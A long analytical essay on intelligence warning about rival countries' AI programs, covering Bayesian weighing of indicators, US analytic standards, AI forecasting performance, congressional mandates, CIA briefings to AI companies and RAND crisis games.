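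Bick and Potter acknowledge that leaders are much less truthful about timing and methods than about their aims. Putin, for example, assured President Barack Obama that Russia would not seize Crimea. Bick and Potter therefore recommend looking for aims that a leader repeats over many years. This is sensible, but in nearly all their examples the leader followed through. To judge how well a repeated threat predicts action, analysts would also have to count the threats that leaders repeated for years and never carried out.

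### Weighing the evidence

A worked example shows how much a few indicators should change an estimate. Suppose analysts initially think there is a 5% chance that a rival has a secret AI program. They notice that its leading researchers have stopped publishing, the same change that made Georgy Flyorov suspect an American bomb project in 1942. The researchers would stop publishing 80% of the time if there were a program and 20% of the time if there weren't.

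Imagine 1,000 such rivals, of which 50 have a program. The researchers go quiet in 40 of those 50, and in 190 of the other 950. Of the 230 rivals whose researchers have gone quiet, 40 have a program, so the chance is now about 17%. In general, if the starting probability is *p*, and the indicator appears with probability *a* if there is a program and *b* if there isn't, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

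*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*].

An agent then reports that a government office is buying advanced chips through front companies. If this indicator is as strong as the first and independent of it, it appears for 32 of the 40 rivals with a program and 38 of the 190 without one. The chance that the rival has a program is now 32 in 70, or about 46%.

But one deception may have produced both indicators, if the rival told its researchers to go quiet and fed the agent a matching story. The second indicator would then appear whenever the first did, so it would add no information and the estimate would stay at 17%. If analysts later proved the deception, they would have to discard the first indicator too, which would return the estimate to near 5%. They would also have to ask why the rival wanted them to believe it had a program.

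Analysts often won't know whether two reports have the same origin. If, before comparing the reports, they think there is an even chance that the second repeats the first, their estimate should be about 24%. That is much closer to the 17% for a single report than to the 46% for two independent ones, because agreement is a reason to suspect a single source. Reports from one source would always agree, while reports from two independent sources often wouldn't.

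The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. After the same two independent indicators, an analyst who began at 1% should be at 14%, and one who began at 20% should be at 80%. Either starting estimate might be reasonable, because there are few known secret AI programs on which to base one. The false-alarm rate matters too, since companies often stop publishing to protect trade secrets. If each indicator appeared 40% of the time without a program instead of 20%, the final estimate would be 17% instead of 46%.

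The numbers are therefore rough, and they are useful mainly for finding where analysts disagree. Two analysts arguing about whether a rival has a secret program may find that they agree about the evidence and disagree only about the starting estimate, or about how often researchers stop publishing for ordinary reasons. They could check how often that happens by looking at other companies.

The same arithmetic applies when an intelligence service tests its agents for lying. Mulligan describes an AI system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory by watching their faces, eyes and heads. If 5% of a service's agents were fabricators, and the system were equally accurate with liars and honest people, about 28% of the agents it flagged would be honest. Mulligan expects it to do worse in the field. At 80% accuracy, about 83% of the flagged agents would be honest, and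 the service would lose them if it dismissed everyone flagged.

### Directive 203

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets the rules for how the US intelligence agencies that ODNI oversees write up their conclusions. It is usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Congress called for such standards in a 2004 reform law. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* dates the first version to 2007 and the latest approval to June 2023.

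The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources. It also sets nine rules of tradecraft. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. They must also address what matters to the reader, argue clearly, explain how their judgment has changed since earlier reports, judge as accurately as they can, and use maps or charts where useful.

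Several of these rules would apply to the data center. Analysts should mention possible deception when they describe their sources. If they assumed the two indicators were independent, they would have to say so and explain what would follow if they weren't. Under the directive, analysts also should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

For probabilities, the directive gives seven bands, each with approved terms.

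| Term | Probability | Estimate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 5% at the start, 17% after one indicator |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 24% after two indicators that may share a source |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 46% after two independent indicators |
| Likely | 55–80% | 77% after three |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 93% after four |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 98% after five |

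Without such a scale, one reader might take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 40%. But the scale can hide important changes. The chance of a secret program more than triples after the first indicator, yet an analyst could call it "very unlikely" both before and after. A decision maker would probably want to know about the increase, because a 17% chance of a disaster may justify preparations that a 5% chance doesn't. The rule about explaining changes should help, but giving the number would be simpler.

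Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgment, meaning how solid they think the evidence and reasoning behind it are. Readers confuse confidence with the probability of the event, so the directive forbids stating both in the same sentence. An analyst might write, "A secret program is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgment because both reports may come from one source."

In practice, analysts confuse the two as well. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, points out that they are hard to separate because good sources affect both probability and confidence. In its example, moderate confidence that the imaginary country of Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow makes sense, but low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade does not, because nobody should be almost certain on the basis of poor evidence. The directive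 never defined high, moderate and low confidence, agencies used different criteria, and many reports seemed to use "moderate" by default. The paper considers improving the guidance, making the levels more rigorous, replacing them, or leaving them alone.

Analysts would do better to say what could change the estimate and by how much. In the example, an analyst could report a 24% chance that would rise to 46% if the two reports proved independent, or fall to 17% if they shared a source. A decision maker would learn far more from that than from "low confidence", and collectors would know what to find out next.

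The Cipher Brief criticizes the directive for listing relevance to decision makers fifth among its nine rules, on page six of eight. The order probably matters less than whether anyone enforces the rules. The rule about political independence is the hardest to enforce. Just Security reports that in May 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy within days of the release of a disputed assessment. Gabbard's deputy chief of staff accused the two of politicizing intelligence. ODNI has an ombuds for complaints about bias, but the ombuds reports to one of the director's deputies. Analysts who have seen colleagues dismissed may soften an unwelcome judgment without being asked.

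### Revising an estimate

An assessment should list in advance the indicators that would change it. If analysts wait until new evidence arrives to decide what it means, they can too easily explain it away, as American analysts did when they discounted the shipments of calcium to the Soviet bomb program.

Missing evidence can also change an estimate. Suppose analysts put the chance of a secret program at 46% and expect a third indicator of the same strength, such as a sudden rise in orders for cooling equipment. If a year passes without it, they should lower their estimate back to 17%.

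This works only if somebody was in a position to see the indicator. In 1962, the United States went 38 days without flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba because officials disagreed about the danger. Analysts had no photographs of missiles and wrongly concluded that there were none, partly because Moscow had never done anything like that before. Brenner (2026) uses the case in *Myth of the AI Oracle* to show the danger of predicting from past behavior. The case also shows why analysts need a record of when collectors were looking and what they could have seen.

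### Methods for thin evidence

Sometimes analysts have hardly any indicators to weigh, either because the rival hides its work well or because nobody knows what to look for. They then have to rely more on imagination, and several methods are meant to keep it disciplined.

One method is red teaming, in which people play the rival. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest giving scientists and engineers the constraints a rival faces and asking what they would do. For example, a team could try to train the best model it can using only chips that a Chinese company can legally buy. Before 2025, this exercise might have given some warning of DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek's engineers had tailored their software closely to their hardware. Americans knew the technique but had mostly stopped using it as computing power kept getting cheaper.

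A red team that assumes a rival will act as the team itself would is mirror-imaging, a danger the political scientist Robert Jervis repeatedly warned about. American engineers who are used to solving problems with better chips might conclude that a Chinese company short of chips would have to smuggle some or fall behind. They might also expect China to keep its best models secret, since leading American companies don't publish theirs.

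The team therefore needs people who know the rival's language, its institutions and what its officials get promoted for, as well as people who know its hardware. Langan Riekhof and Lin want to combine experts on the country with experts on the technology from both government and industry. Before relying on a team, an agency could test it by asking it to predict decisions that the rival has already made but the team hasn't heard about. If the team keeps predicting what Americans would have done, its forecasts about secret programs won't be very useful.

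Building a prototype gives firmer evidence about what is possible. If a small team can make a drone guidance system from parts sold in ordinary shops, a rival can probably make one too. But a working prototype doesn't show that the rival has thought of making one or wants to. A failed prototype is even weaker evidence, because the rival may have better ideas, more time or data the team lacked.

Scenarios help when the question is unclear. Planners describe several possible futures, such as a rival's sudden success in codebreaking, and work out what would happen before and after each one. The exercise may suggest new indicators or show that nobody has a plan. But a detailed story can seem more probable than it is, and people may refuse to consider the scenario that matters. In 1941, senior American officers declined to play a wargame about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it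 too improbable.

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that intelligence organizations in the United States and Israel have had units for this purpose for decades. Israel's did not prevent Hamas's surprise attack of October 7, 2023. Colleagues may discount an objection because they know that raising objections is the advocate's job. This might be less likely if the advocate had a specific task, such as looking for evidence that two apparently independent reports came from the same source.

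Net assessment compares both sides' strengths and weaknesses as they would meet in a real contest. For example, an analyst assessing a rival's robotic aircraft would also consider whether the home side can jam them and whether the rival has practiced without radio links. The method needs frank information about the analyst's own country, which foreign intelligence services don't usually collect and armed forces may not want to share. It can also give false assurance if someone reduces the comparison to a single number, as the KGB did in Operation RYaN.

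### What AI can add to warning

AI could help with almost every step, from translating documents to suggesting explanations that analysts haven't considered. Langan Riekhof and Lin expect it to run and compare wargames in minutes instead of weeks. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that ODNI was drafting policies and standards to speed up agencies' use of AI.

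In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) examined how well AI could predict international crises. The study was a joint project of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They reviewed three years of research and interviewed officials, academics and companies in both countries. As of April 2025, they found no AI system that could consistently predict where a crisis would break out or what would follow. They saw more promise in using AI for narrower tasks, such as tracking indicators of conflict and quickly setting out the possible consequences after a shock.

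How far ahead these systems can forecast depends on the question. Some score a country's risk of instability years in advance, but these scores often add little to what experts already know, such as that Niger is less stable than Denmark. Others forecast the result of an expected event, such as an election, over a period of months. Systems that predict exactly where something will happen usually work only days or weeks ahead.

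Crises are rare, and researchers have recorded them inconsistently. Most of the datasets that Balakrishnan and colleagues describe contain at most hundreds of examples, while a good model might need tens of thousands. It is also hard to predict which individuals will matter. Nobody was monitoring the Tunisian fruit seller whose self-immolation in 2010 set off the Arab Spring. To model leaders better, Balakrishnan and colleagues propose collecting data on their beliefs, biases, emotional reactions and ways of reasoning. This data would help analysts judge how a rival sees AI, but they could easily fill gaps in it with their own assumptions. Balakrishnan and colleagues advise analysts to compare a model's output with other evidence rather than treat it as a finished assessment.

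AI forecasting has improved a great deal since their study. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between AI systems and its best human forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the humans beat a team of the best AI systems by about 20 points per question. By the summer of 2026, the humans' lead was down to 0.26 points, which could easily be luck (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). An AI also won one of the site's seasonal cups for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

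In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported similar results on another test. Several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. One system, from Cassi AI, scored higher than the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

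In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their predictions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledged that its human baseline was old. But the Metaculus contests use current human forecasts and had similar results, so AI now matches the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

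Good Judgment also objects that AI forecasters can rely too much on market prices, which is more important for intelligence. When an earlier model, GPT-4.5, was given prediction-market prices, its forecasts correlated almost perfectly with them (0.994). In a Financial Times test on US interest rates, an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market data. Nobody runs a well-informed public market on whether a rival has a secret AI program, so a system that depended on market prices would lack them for that question.

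Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, identifies conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens, as an open problem. Analysts need these forecasts to weigh an indicator. If researchers stop publishing, for example, the analyst has to estimate how often that would happen if there were a secret program and how often if there weren't. An AI that predicts elections very well might still be poor at this, and its answers about programs that stay secret are hard to check.

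Some evidence also suggests that AI systems revise their forecasts poorly. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites research in which models responded to new evidence inconsistently and too cautiously. In the worked example, an overcautious system might move from 5% to only 8% after the first indicator. The newest forecasting systems may do better, and an agency could test this by giving them old cases with altered names and adding the evidence one piece at a time.

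For now, AI forecasters are probably most useful on smaller questions with public answers. An agency could ask whether a company will release its next model openly by March, or whether a province will double its electricity supply within a year. Analysts could look more closely wherever a result was unexpected, and the agency would soon learn how accurate its forecasters were. Adding more systems won't necessarily help. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than a team of the best ten.

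### Bad data and uncritical analysts

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026), an article in *International Security*, argues that AI can't eliminate strategic surprise. Brenner, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, expects AI to improve planning and short-term forecasts. But an AI system often won't have the data it needs, because targets such as North Korea are hard to spy on, and laws and secrecy rules keep agencies from combining what they have. Rivals will also feed it false information. Artificial training data can't fill the gap, because it imitates the past, and the most damaging surprises are often things a rival has never done before.

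A rival can also react to a forecast. A government that expects an attack may move its forces, and the attacker may then change its plan. Michael Handel described a related paradox in which the riskier an attack seems, the less the victim expects it, which makes it less risky for the attacker. Brenner accepts that AI could learn about this paradox but not that AI could remove it.

Brenner's historical cases are nearly all human failures, so they don't show that AI would do worse. In 1973, Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt couldn't risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to cross. A good AI system might have given that evidence more weight, although it could not have made anyone listen. Brenner is more persuasive about manipulated data. If a rival planted the same false story on a hundred websites, an AI system could count a hundred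 indicators where there was only one. Even five indicators as strong as those in the example would raise the estimated chance of a secret program from 5% to 98% if the system wrongly treated them as independent.

Analysts may also trust AI too much. Language models produce fluent, confident prose even when they are wrong, and a busy analyst may accept a draft without checking it. A model can also influence the analysis before drafting begins. If an analyst asks for possible explanations of the data center and the model lists only the secret program and the cloud company, the analyst may never consider a bluff. A reviewer who saw only the finished report would not know that the list came from a model.

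If every analyst uses the same model, their reports may agree for that reason alone, and a decision maker might mistake two teams' matching conclusions for independent confirmation. Models may also tend to produce common interpretations, which is a drawback when the purpose is to find an uncommon one. Junior analysts who ask a model instead of a senior colleague may get less practice defending an argument, so in ten years fewer people may be able to tell when the model is wrong.

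Agencies can reduce these risks with fairly little effort. Analysts could state in their reports which parts came from AI and what they asked it. Different teams could use different models. Analysts could record their own explanations and estimates before consulting a model, so a reviewer could see what the model had changed. Managers could occasionally insert an error in an AI draft and count how many analysts caught it.

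## Who does the monitoring and how decision makers use it

An assessment can prevent a surprise only if someone is assigned to make it and someone else is prepared to act on it. The US Congress has begun to assign these assessments, but so far it has asked mostly about rivals' military applications and adoption of AI, and very little about rivals' beliefs or the AI tools their leaders use.

### What Congress has asked for

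The most relevant body is the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, a panel of senior Pentagon officials. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defense policy act, gave the secretary of defense until April 1, 2026, to set it up. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-highest officer, co-chair it. Other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the officials in charge of buying weapons, research, intelligence and the budget.

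Two of the committee's six duties concern rivals. It must assess how adversaries' AI technology, operations and doctrine may develop, including any pursuit of AGI. It must also analyze the threat from their use of advanced AI and propose ways to counter it. The other four concern the general progress of AI and the Pentagon's own use of it. The act as a whole has a similar balance. In a legal commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many meant to speed up adoption.

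The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it could produce the report after three or four meetings. Its authority ends on December 31, 2027. One report is not much for a subject that changes so fast. In late 2026, the American lead on one index of AI models grew by half in little more than a month.

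U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) includes that year's intelligence act. It provides for a China mission manager to coordinate intelligence agencies' work on the country, and for a strategy on sharing intelligence about emerging technologies. It also calls for a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint assessment, on Chinese biotechnology. Its section headings list no such estimate on Chinese AI, but the agencies may have written one anyway, since they keep most estimates secret.

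The Senate Intelligence Committee sent its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) to the full Senate in May 2026. The bill's provisions were still proposals in August, when the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explained them. If Congress passes the bill, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the spy agencies, would study how the agencies' own use of AI could contribute to inadvertent escalation, meaning a conflict that grows without anyone intending it. IARPA would also study what might go wrong when adversaries' AI systems interact with American ones.

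Another provision would require the director of national intelligence to analyze the risks of exporting AI technology at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed the export. This provision ties an assessment to a decision more closely than any other in the bill, because the license would have to wait for the analysis. The bill would also write Directive 203 into law and create a task force to warn of Chinese military aggression against Taiwan.

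Parts of the bill would not help. It would repeal the intelligence agencies' Foreign Languages Program and a framework for cross-disciplinary training. The agencies could still teach languages in other ways, but a good assessment of Chinese AI needs people who know both Chinese and computing.

| Duty | Beliefs about AI | Leaders' AI tools | Military applications | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
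| Steering committee | Only whether a rival pursues AGI | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes, through operations and doctrine |
| IARPA study of escalation (proposed) | No | American agencies' tools only | No | No |
| IARPA study of interacting systems (proposed) | No | Only where they interact with American ones | Possibly | No |
| Export analyses (proposed) | No | No | Probably | No |
| Taiwan task force (proposed) | Only as a clue to intentions | Only as a clue to intentions | Yes, if relevant to an attack | Yes, if relevant to an attack |

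Monitoring a rival's pursuit of AGI is a poor way to learn what its leaders believe about it. Beijing might fund AGI research as one project among many, or because it thinks the first country to succeed will dominate the rest. Only in the second case would an American breakthrough look like an emergency to Beijing. If the bill passes, Washington will study how its own AI could mislead it into a crisis, but oddly, nobody has an explicit duty to study the same risk from the AI tools used to brief Xi Jinping. The steering committee could do so without a new law, since "operational" trajectories could easily include how a rival's commanders make decisions.

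The agencies' main public statement is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the director of national intelligence presents to Congress each year. In the 2025 edition, the agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That judgment describes China's aim but not how worried its leaders are about failing, which matters more for predicting a preventive attack.

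Some have also proposed adding AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. This would be useful because readers could see how the judgment changed from year to year. But having to write about Chinese AGI every year might lead the Pentagon to read too much into scant evidence, and Chinese officials would read the report too. The proposals would work better if they also had the Pentagon report evidence against a Chinese drive for AGI.

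### Britain, other allies and China

Britain divides the work differently. Its AI Security Institute, which helped test Kimi K3, is part of the government's science and technology department. The institute can measure what a Chinese model does, but the intelligence services and the Joint Intelligence Committee judge what Beijing intends. The committee includes the heads of the services and senior officials from policy departments, so important readers see an assessment before it is finished.

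The disadvantage is that policy can influence intelligence judgments. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraq found that publishing a dossier with the Joint Intelligence Committee's authority had made the evidence look stronger than it was. The American system keeps analysts further from policymakers, at least formally, but policymakers are less likely to read what the analysts write.

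Allies can share warnings, as the Five Eyes did when they warned about AI and cyberattacks in June 2026. The Senate bill calls for better cooperation with partners in the Indo-Pacific and would have Washington give Ukraine and NATO members early warning of Russian aggression. Smaller allies need such help because few of them can track Chinese chips or recruit agents in Chinese laboratories. But an ally that receives only the conclusion can't check it. In early 2022 many European governments disbelieved American and British warnings about Ukraine, even though photographs of tanks could support them. Claims about a secret AI program would be harder to support with photographs.

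Some allied governments are practicing how they would respond to a crisis caused with AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing such a crisis. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

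China was monitoring foreign technology long before it had an AI industry. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China dates from 1956 and is part of a network that collects, translates and summarizes foreign research. The network has employed tens of thousands of people since the 1980s. It serves laboratories and companies as well as ministries, so the people who know what is worth collecting can ask for it. This should make China good at noticing a new American technique, but less good at working out what the American government means to do with it, since a translated paper on training methods contains nothing about whether Washington would sabotage a data center.

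### AI companies as sources and customers

The American government has traditionally refused to do for its companies what China's network does for Chinese ones, but that may be changing. On December 8, 2026, The Washington Post reported that the CIA was sharing some top-secret intelligence on Chinese AI with leading American developers. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) describes this as a way to help those companies keep their lead over China.

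According to *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026), a new CIA unit tells US AI companies where China is advancing or struggling and which American technologies Chinese spies are after. The report relies on one current and two former officials. Officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company as recipients, but the Post could not confirm which of them take part or how detailed the briefings are. The level of detail matters because telling a company that Chinese spies want its training code is ordinary counterintelligence, whereas telling it how a Chinese competitor solved an engineering problem would be industrial espionage.

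TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that in 2014 President Barack Obama banned collecting intelligence to give American companies an advantage, and that President Joe Biden's 2022 order on electronic surveillance repeated the principle. The CIA would not explain how the briefings fit with Biden's order, although the current official said Congress had been told. In a partial precedent, the agency gave stolen Soviet weapons plans to American defense contractors during the Cold War, but those contractors were building weapons for the government. The AI companies sell to everyone and compete with one another, so the CIA could distort the market just by choosing which of them to brief.

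The government still has good reason to stay close to AI companies. As The Washington Times (2025) noted in its report on Mitre's testimony, companies may well develop AGI before any government does. They also see things that spies can't. A developer may notice foreign accounts extracting its model's abilities, hackers trying to copy the model itself, or an army using its product to write malicious code.

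The Senate Intelligence Committee wants the government and AI developers to share information with each other. Its bill would create a three-year pilot program at the National Security Agency for sharing threat intelligence with frontier developers. The committee's report directs counterintelligence officials and the FBI to brief AI companies and researchers and to ask them for voluntary information about foreign misuse, theft and sabotage. It also favors giving leading people in AI faster security clearances or one-time access to particular secrets.

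Companies, however, have a stake in what they report. They may want subsidies, cheaper electricity or restrictions on a Chinese competitor, and a frightening account of Chinese progress helps with all of these. Two-way sharing also makes it easier to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a company tells the FBI that a Chinese laboratory is copying its model. The CIA uses this in an assessment and briefs other companies on it, and one of their executives then tells Congress that US intelligence has confirmed the first company's suspicions. Congress now appears to have two sources, but both claims come from the same company. In the earlier example of a secret AI program, that mistake raised the estimate from 17% to 46%. The CIA unit could prevent it by recording which company each claim came from and by collecting the companies' own estimates before briefing them.

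Within a day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China was "gravely concerned" and accused American intelligence agencies of stealing other countries' trade secrets, as Stan reports from the ministry's transcript. Global Times' *China expresses serious concern over CIA aid to US AI firms* (2026) also includes a line about unscrupulously seeking absolute advantage and a technological monopoly.

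A public protest like this reveals little about what Chinese leaders think, but the briefings may affect their beliefs. A Chinese official who had regarded American AI companies as private businesses now has some reason to treat them as part of the American state, and therefore to see their progress as a military threat. The program may also make Chinese laboratories more secretive, and if they published fewer models, the CIA would have more difficulty studying their work.

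### RAND's crisis exercises

Governments have never faced a crisis over AGI, so the nearest thing to evidence about how they would use intelligence in one comes from games. In RAND's Infinite Potential series, players respond to an invented crisis as if advising the president. Girven, who works on the series, reports 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, with a total of more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per session.

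Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, is the scenario most relevant to strategic warning. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how it begins. US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says its own model has crossed a threshold the company considers AGI, and asks for government support.

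The players first struggled to decide whether 12 months was realistic, and whether the American company had really built AGI or just wanted money. They had no settled definition of AGI, and their estimates of how much time they had depended partly on which one they used. They also argued about what was holding AI companies back. Many wanted more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories access to classified data.

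The $200 billion figure is hard to interpret on its own. It is large, but less than a third of what four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026. An analyst would want to know whether the money was new, how much of it would go to a single training project, and where China would get the chips. The players would also have benefited from knowing why the Party had chosen a 12-month deadline. The deadline would be alarming if it was based on engineers' estimates, but much less so if an official had invented it to please Xi.

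The players' views of first-mover advantage drove many of their choices. Players who thought AGI would bring such an advantage favored more aggressive responses, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about AI's threat to humanity tended to recommend slowing China down or speeding America up. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

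The players had all received the same intelligence but disagreed about what China's progress would mean, so a better estimate of that progress would not have been enough to bring them together. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. That is a reasonable request, but nobody knows how to do this yet, and an agency under pressure might produce an answer that sounded far more certain than it was. It would be safer to start work now and study separately how long a rival would take to copy the model and how much the leader could do in that time.

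These games are modest evidence. The players had two hours, no real responsibility and no Chinese counterpart who could react. Predd and colleagues describe what players said, so it is hard to tell whether a belief in first-mover advantage led to hawkish choices or hawkish players were more inclined to believe in it. Still, the result fits what Mueller expects of real leaders.

The other scenarios involve different kinds of surprise. Girven lists Cyber Surprise among those whose results were still to come in late 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs with a simulated committee of the National Security Council. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 participants dealt with a pandemic that began when someone accidentally released a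 virus designed by AI. An intelligence service that watched only for hostile plans would have no warning of such an accident.

### Warnings that leaders don't act on

The players in these games had to respond, but real leaders can set a warning aside. In a 1978 article on why intelligence failures are inevitable, Richard Betts concluded that decision makers had most often made the crucial mistakes in the best-known cases. Analysts had sometimes made them, and the people who collect information seldom had. Betts's later work on surprise attacks found that the victims usually had some warning but responded too late or too weakly.

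Leaders often have understandable reasons for not acting on warnings. Stalin received many reports in 1941 that Germany was about to attack, but he suspected some were British tricks and feared that visible preparations would provoke Hitler. In May 1973, Israel partly mobilized when Egypt seemed to be preparing for war. The mobilization was expensive, and no attack came. The head of Israeli military intelligence had said that war was unlikely, so he was more persuasive when he said the same thing in October and was wrong.

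A leader may well stop listening to warnings even if the analysts are right about the odds every time. Suppose preparing for a surprise costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 50. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of the surprise is above 10%. A leader told that there is a 17% chance that a rival has a secret AI program should prepare, even though the program probably doesn't exist. But if the leader receives five independent warnings like this and prepares each time, there is a 39% chance that all five are false alarms and the leader will have spent 25 without preventing any loss.

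AI is likely to make this worse. Each new model brings new possible threats, and many warnings will be about things that have never happened. Specialists who had followed DeepSeek before R1 had plenty of evidence, but senior officials had no particular decision to make about it. A warning is easier to use if it is tied to a decision. An agency could agree with its readers beforehand that the government will start replacing its most exposed codes if the chance of a codebreaking discovery passes, say, 10%. Leaders would then be debating the estimate instead of working out a response from scratch.

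Betts was skeptical that reorganizing intelligence would solve the problem, because each fix tends to make something else worse. Warning earlier, for example, leads to more false alarms.

### Exaggerated warnings and the missile gap

A leader can also respond too strongly. Suppose the preparations in the example would alarm the rival into taking steps that cost another 10, whether or not it had a secret program. Preparing would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a secret program were above 30%. A 17% chance would justify quiet measures such as replacing codes or protecting data centers, but not a crash program to reach AGI first. An analyst who rounded 17% up to "likely" to get the leader's attention could push the government into the wrong response.

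The best-known precedent is the missile gap. After Sputnik, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1960 the US Air Force forecast about 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy forecast about 50. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the claim that the United States was falling behind. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers.

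The Air Force operated most of the missiles and bombers that a missile gap would justify buying, while the other services competed with it for money. Its analysts may have been sincere, but it is hard to believe that the order of the forecasts was a coincidence. Even after analysts corrected the estimates, the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although it had other reasons for wanting them. When a Pentagon official announced the American lead in October 1961, Soviet leaders learned that their bluff had failed. Some historians count this among the Soviet reasons for sending missiles to Cuba a year later.

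A claimed AI gap could be harder to disprove than the missile gap, because satellites could count missile launchers but can't photograph an unreleased model or an algorithm. The claim would also have more supporters, since AI companies, defense contractors and politicians could all gain from it. Even a false claim could do damage. In a RAND model, each side decides whether to speed up AGI by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks, and an exaggerated warning raises the perceived benefits. The incentives in the model favor speeding up until the two sides share an understanding of the global dangers and can coordinate. Frelinger and Mueller likewise attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage.

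Warnings can also understate a threat, so this isn't a reason to assume that they are usually exaggerated. The CIA expected the Soviet atomic bomb much later than it arrived, and a decade later it expected the Soviets to build missiles much faster than they did. A government that had overcorrected for the mistake of 1949 would have been easy to convince that there was a missile gap.

### Separating the assessors from the builders

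One proposed safeguard is to keep the people who assess rivals' AI separate from the people who build AI. The steering committee mixes the two. Of the 13 posts the law names as members, only the under secretary for intelligence and security is mainly concerned with intelligence. Another member is the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. *Modifications to Joint Artificial Intelligence Research, Development, and Transition Activities* (Harrigan, 2026), an amendment, would have that officer lead the department's efforts to develop and deploy AI. Someone in that job has a clear stake in assessments that China is moving fast.

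Completely separating analysts from AI developers would be a mistake, though, because the analysts would miss much of what is going on. Langan Riekhof and Lin partly blame Washington's surprise over DeepSeek on too little contact of this kind. The Senate bill would create a fellowship for intelligence employees to work at technology companies and bring the experience back. That seems worth the risk that some of them will adopt the companies' opinions.

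Assessors who are independent of the builders can also judge badly. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, write a competing assessment of Soviet strategy. The panel considered whether the Soviet Union had found a way to detect American submarines without listening for them. It had no evidence of such a system, and suggested that the lack of evidence might be because the Soviets had already deployed one. The panel's members were not trying to sell a submarine detector, but they had been chosen partly because they took a darker view of Moscow than the CIA did.

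A narrower rule would probably do more good. Engineers from companies and Pentagon programs could check whether a claimed advance is technically plausible, and analysts with no stake in an AI budget would judge how likely it is that the rival has made it. Assessments would list which companies had supplied evidence and what they stood to gain. The agency could also record both groups' predictions about things that will soon become public, such as the test results of the next Chinese models, and check them against what happened. If the engineers kept predicting Chinese breakthroughs that didn't come, readers would know to trust them less about secret programs.
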